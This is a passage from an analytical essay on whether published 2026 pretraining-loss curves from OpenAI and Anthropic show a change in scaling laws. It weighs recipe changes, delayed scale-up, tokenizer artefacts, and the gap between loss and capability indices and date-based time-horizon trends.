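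Better data clearly matter, but a saving measured at one level of compute can't show whether the exponent changed. If only the coefficient changed, the saving would be the same at every scale. If a better corpus raised the task-frequency exponent from 1.3 to 1.4, the saving would grow about 4.5-fold with every thousandfold increase in compute. Repeating the experiment over a wide range of compute, and measuring loss on a neutral text as well as the benchmarks, could show which of these happened. The experiment would also have to control the training settings, since Barkeshli's team got different exponents just by changing them.

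### The losses of frontier models

Developers rarely publish the losses of their largest models, so those models are hard to use as a test. OpenAI did so on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Log-perplexity, the natural log of perplexity, is the cross-entropy loss. The data cover 13 base models (models before any reinforcement learning) since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unseen code from OpenAI's own software.

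Two days later, the evaluation organization METR plotted these losses against date. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 per year before the break and by 0.156 per year after it, about seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other fits put the speedup at four to ten times.

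Anthropic followed on 4 December with its own curve, published in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, led the 2020 work on scaling laws. The Chinese trade outlet 机器之心 reported the values in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. Between Mythos Preview in April 2026 and an unreleased model in November, it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, or about 0.043 a year.

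About half of that recent drop comes from unreleased models. Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, had a loss of 0.237, which is 0.013 below Mythos Preview's. An unreleased model appears on the chart before it would have reached the public, so adding such models at the end makes the curve steeper. Cotra and Denain left OpenAI's unreleased model out of their fit. According to Techkoll, METR also sees a speed-up at Anthropic, but it is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The companies used different text, so a loss of 0.25 on one chart can't be compared with a loss of 0.9 on the other.

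### Why dates can't test a scaling law

A scaling law holds the recipe fixed, while a plot against date lets both the recipe and the compute change:

$$L(t) = E + c(t)\,C(t)^{-b}$$

If the coefficient c stayed constant and compute C grew by the same factor every year, the reducible loss would fall exponentially over time and the total loss would level off. If the curve steepens instead, then compute grew faster, the recipe improved or the measurements are wrong. The exponent need not have changed, though the steepening doesn't show that the old value was right. Each point on the chart also comes from a different recipe, so a law for a fixed recipe isn't meant to relate any two of them.

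The loss fell from 0.904 for GPT-4o to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The size of this drop is hard to interpret, as older fits were, because nobody knows the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code. Assuming a compute exponent of 1/6, the drop corresponds to using about 3 times as much compute if the irreducible loss is zero, 14 times if it is 0.5, and 1,400 times if it is 0.7.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the losses plotted against training compute. That would remove one source of confusion but not the changes in training recipe, which appear to be large. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each, and often far fewer. Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than larger training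 runs. If so, the Anthropic curve mostly reflects changes in recipe.

Both the mixture account and the fixed-exponent theory are consistent with this. Better recipes could lower the coefficients, and they could also change what the models learn. OpenAI measures the loss on code, so a larger share of code in the training data should lower it, even if the models get no better at predicting other text. Dai and Zheng's experiments with blended data showed that the proportions of the blend affect the loss on each kind of text. OpenAI hasn't published the proportions for these models, so a larger share of code is only a possible explanation.

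A delayed scale-up could also produce the break. In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the accumulated improvements together and then used computing capacity it already had. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat, but doesn't claim that it is certainly true.

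A plot of loss against date can break sharply even when the relation between loss and effective compute stays the same. Suppose compute and recipe improvements together raise effective compute tenfold each year, and the scaling exponent is 1/6. The reducible loss then falls by 32% a year. If a developer instead releases nothing new for two years and applies the whole thousandfold gain in the third, the curve stays flat and then falls by 68%.

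gw's account seems the most economical explanation for OpenAI's curve, because it also explains why the years before 2026 were so flat. It fits Anthropic less well, since Anthropic's loss had no comparable plateau across the whole period. Anthropic's speed-up is also smaller, however, so it leaves less to explain.

### Could the measurements create the break?

The flat stretch may be partly an artefact of a change in tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The published losses may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and a loss of 0.90 per token becomes 0.95 even though the model predicts the code equally well.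 That increase would offset about two years of progress at the earlier rate of 0.022 a year. The tokenizer change wouldn't explain the fall since February unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the broader worry that the shape of the graph is an artefact, which Don't Worry About the Vase considers possible but unlikely. OpenAI acknowledges that the set of unseen code is small. A small test set matters less when every model is tested on the same one, because a hard passage is hard for all of them, but it matters more if some models have trained on similar text.

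Some training and testing choices can also raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model. According to 机器之心, Kaplan mentions several, including how the learning rate falls at the end of training, whether the developer adds other objectives to next-token prediction, and whether the test data have an unfamiliar format. Experimenters using a fixed recipe hold these factors constant, but developers releasing a series of commercial models over four years do not.

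### Equal loss and unequal capability

Even a reliable forecast of the loss would leave much of a finished model's ability unpredicted. 机器之心 gives losses next to scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
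| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Much of this gain comes from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) also notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving problems, and it happens after the developers have measured the loss. GPT-4.5 even scores 12 points lower than o3, although it predicts text better.

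The opposite mismatch occurred in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but neither ECI nor METR's own capability index had a matching break. In a research note of 5 December, summarized by Techkoll, METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for instance to reason at length before answering. Under this hypothesis, better use of tokens can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes, and the balance between this kind of progress and progress in lowering the loss has varied over time. Both indexes let models use as many tokens as are useful, so the indexes could have risen steadily while the loss was flat, with no jump when it started to fall.

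A later stage could plausibly change how a network uses what it has learned. This would alter the link between loss and ability rather than the loss law itself. Michaud's quantization model, the softmax theory and the critical-point accounts all describe how a network fits its training text, and none of them covers such a stage.

### Trends that run on dates

METR's best-known forecast uses time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR plots it against release date, and the usual summary is a doubling time, which describes exponential growth over time, not a power law in scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes the logarithm of the horizon before fitting, so a straight line means exponential growth.

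The terms are easy to mix up because one of the eight curves Epoch AI tried is also called a power law. In that curve, the score rises as a power of the time since a starting date, and compute doesn't appear. On three of four capability measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and the reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, which gives models five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools, showed no such break.

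Comparing developers suggests that such breaks come from changes in method. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) argues that OpenAI's ECI trend became about twice as steep in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company had a single speed-up, which would make sense if both adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, but at different times. A scaling law for a fixed training recipe could not have predicted when either speed-up would happen.

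Exponential growth over time is compatible with a power law in compute, but it doesn't determine the exponent. If time horizons and compute both grow fourfold a year, the horizon is proportional to compute. If compute only doubles each year, the same trend implies that the horizon grows as compute squared. The training recipe surely improves over the same period too, so part of the growth comes from the recipe rather than from compute.

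The date trend is robust to uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-ran METR's analysis with realistic uncertainty in those times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number moves the line up or down on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope.

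Even a well-measured slope holds only while whatever produces it persists. If a developer's compute stopped growing next year, a forecast based on dates would still predict the same trend, whereas a scaling law would predict no further gain from compute for a fixed training recipe.
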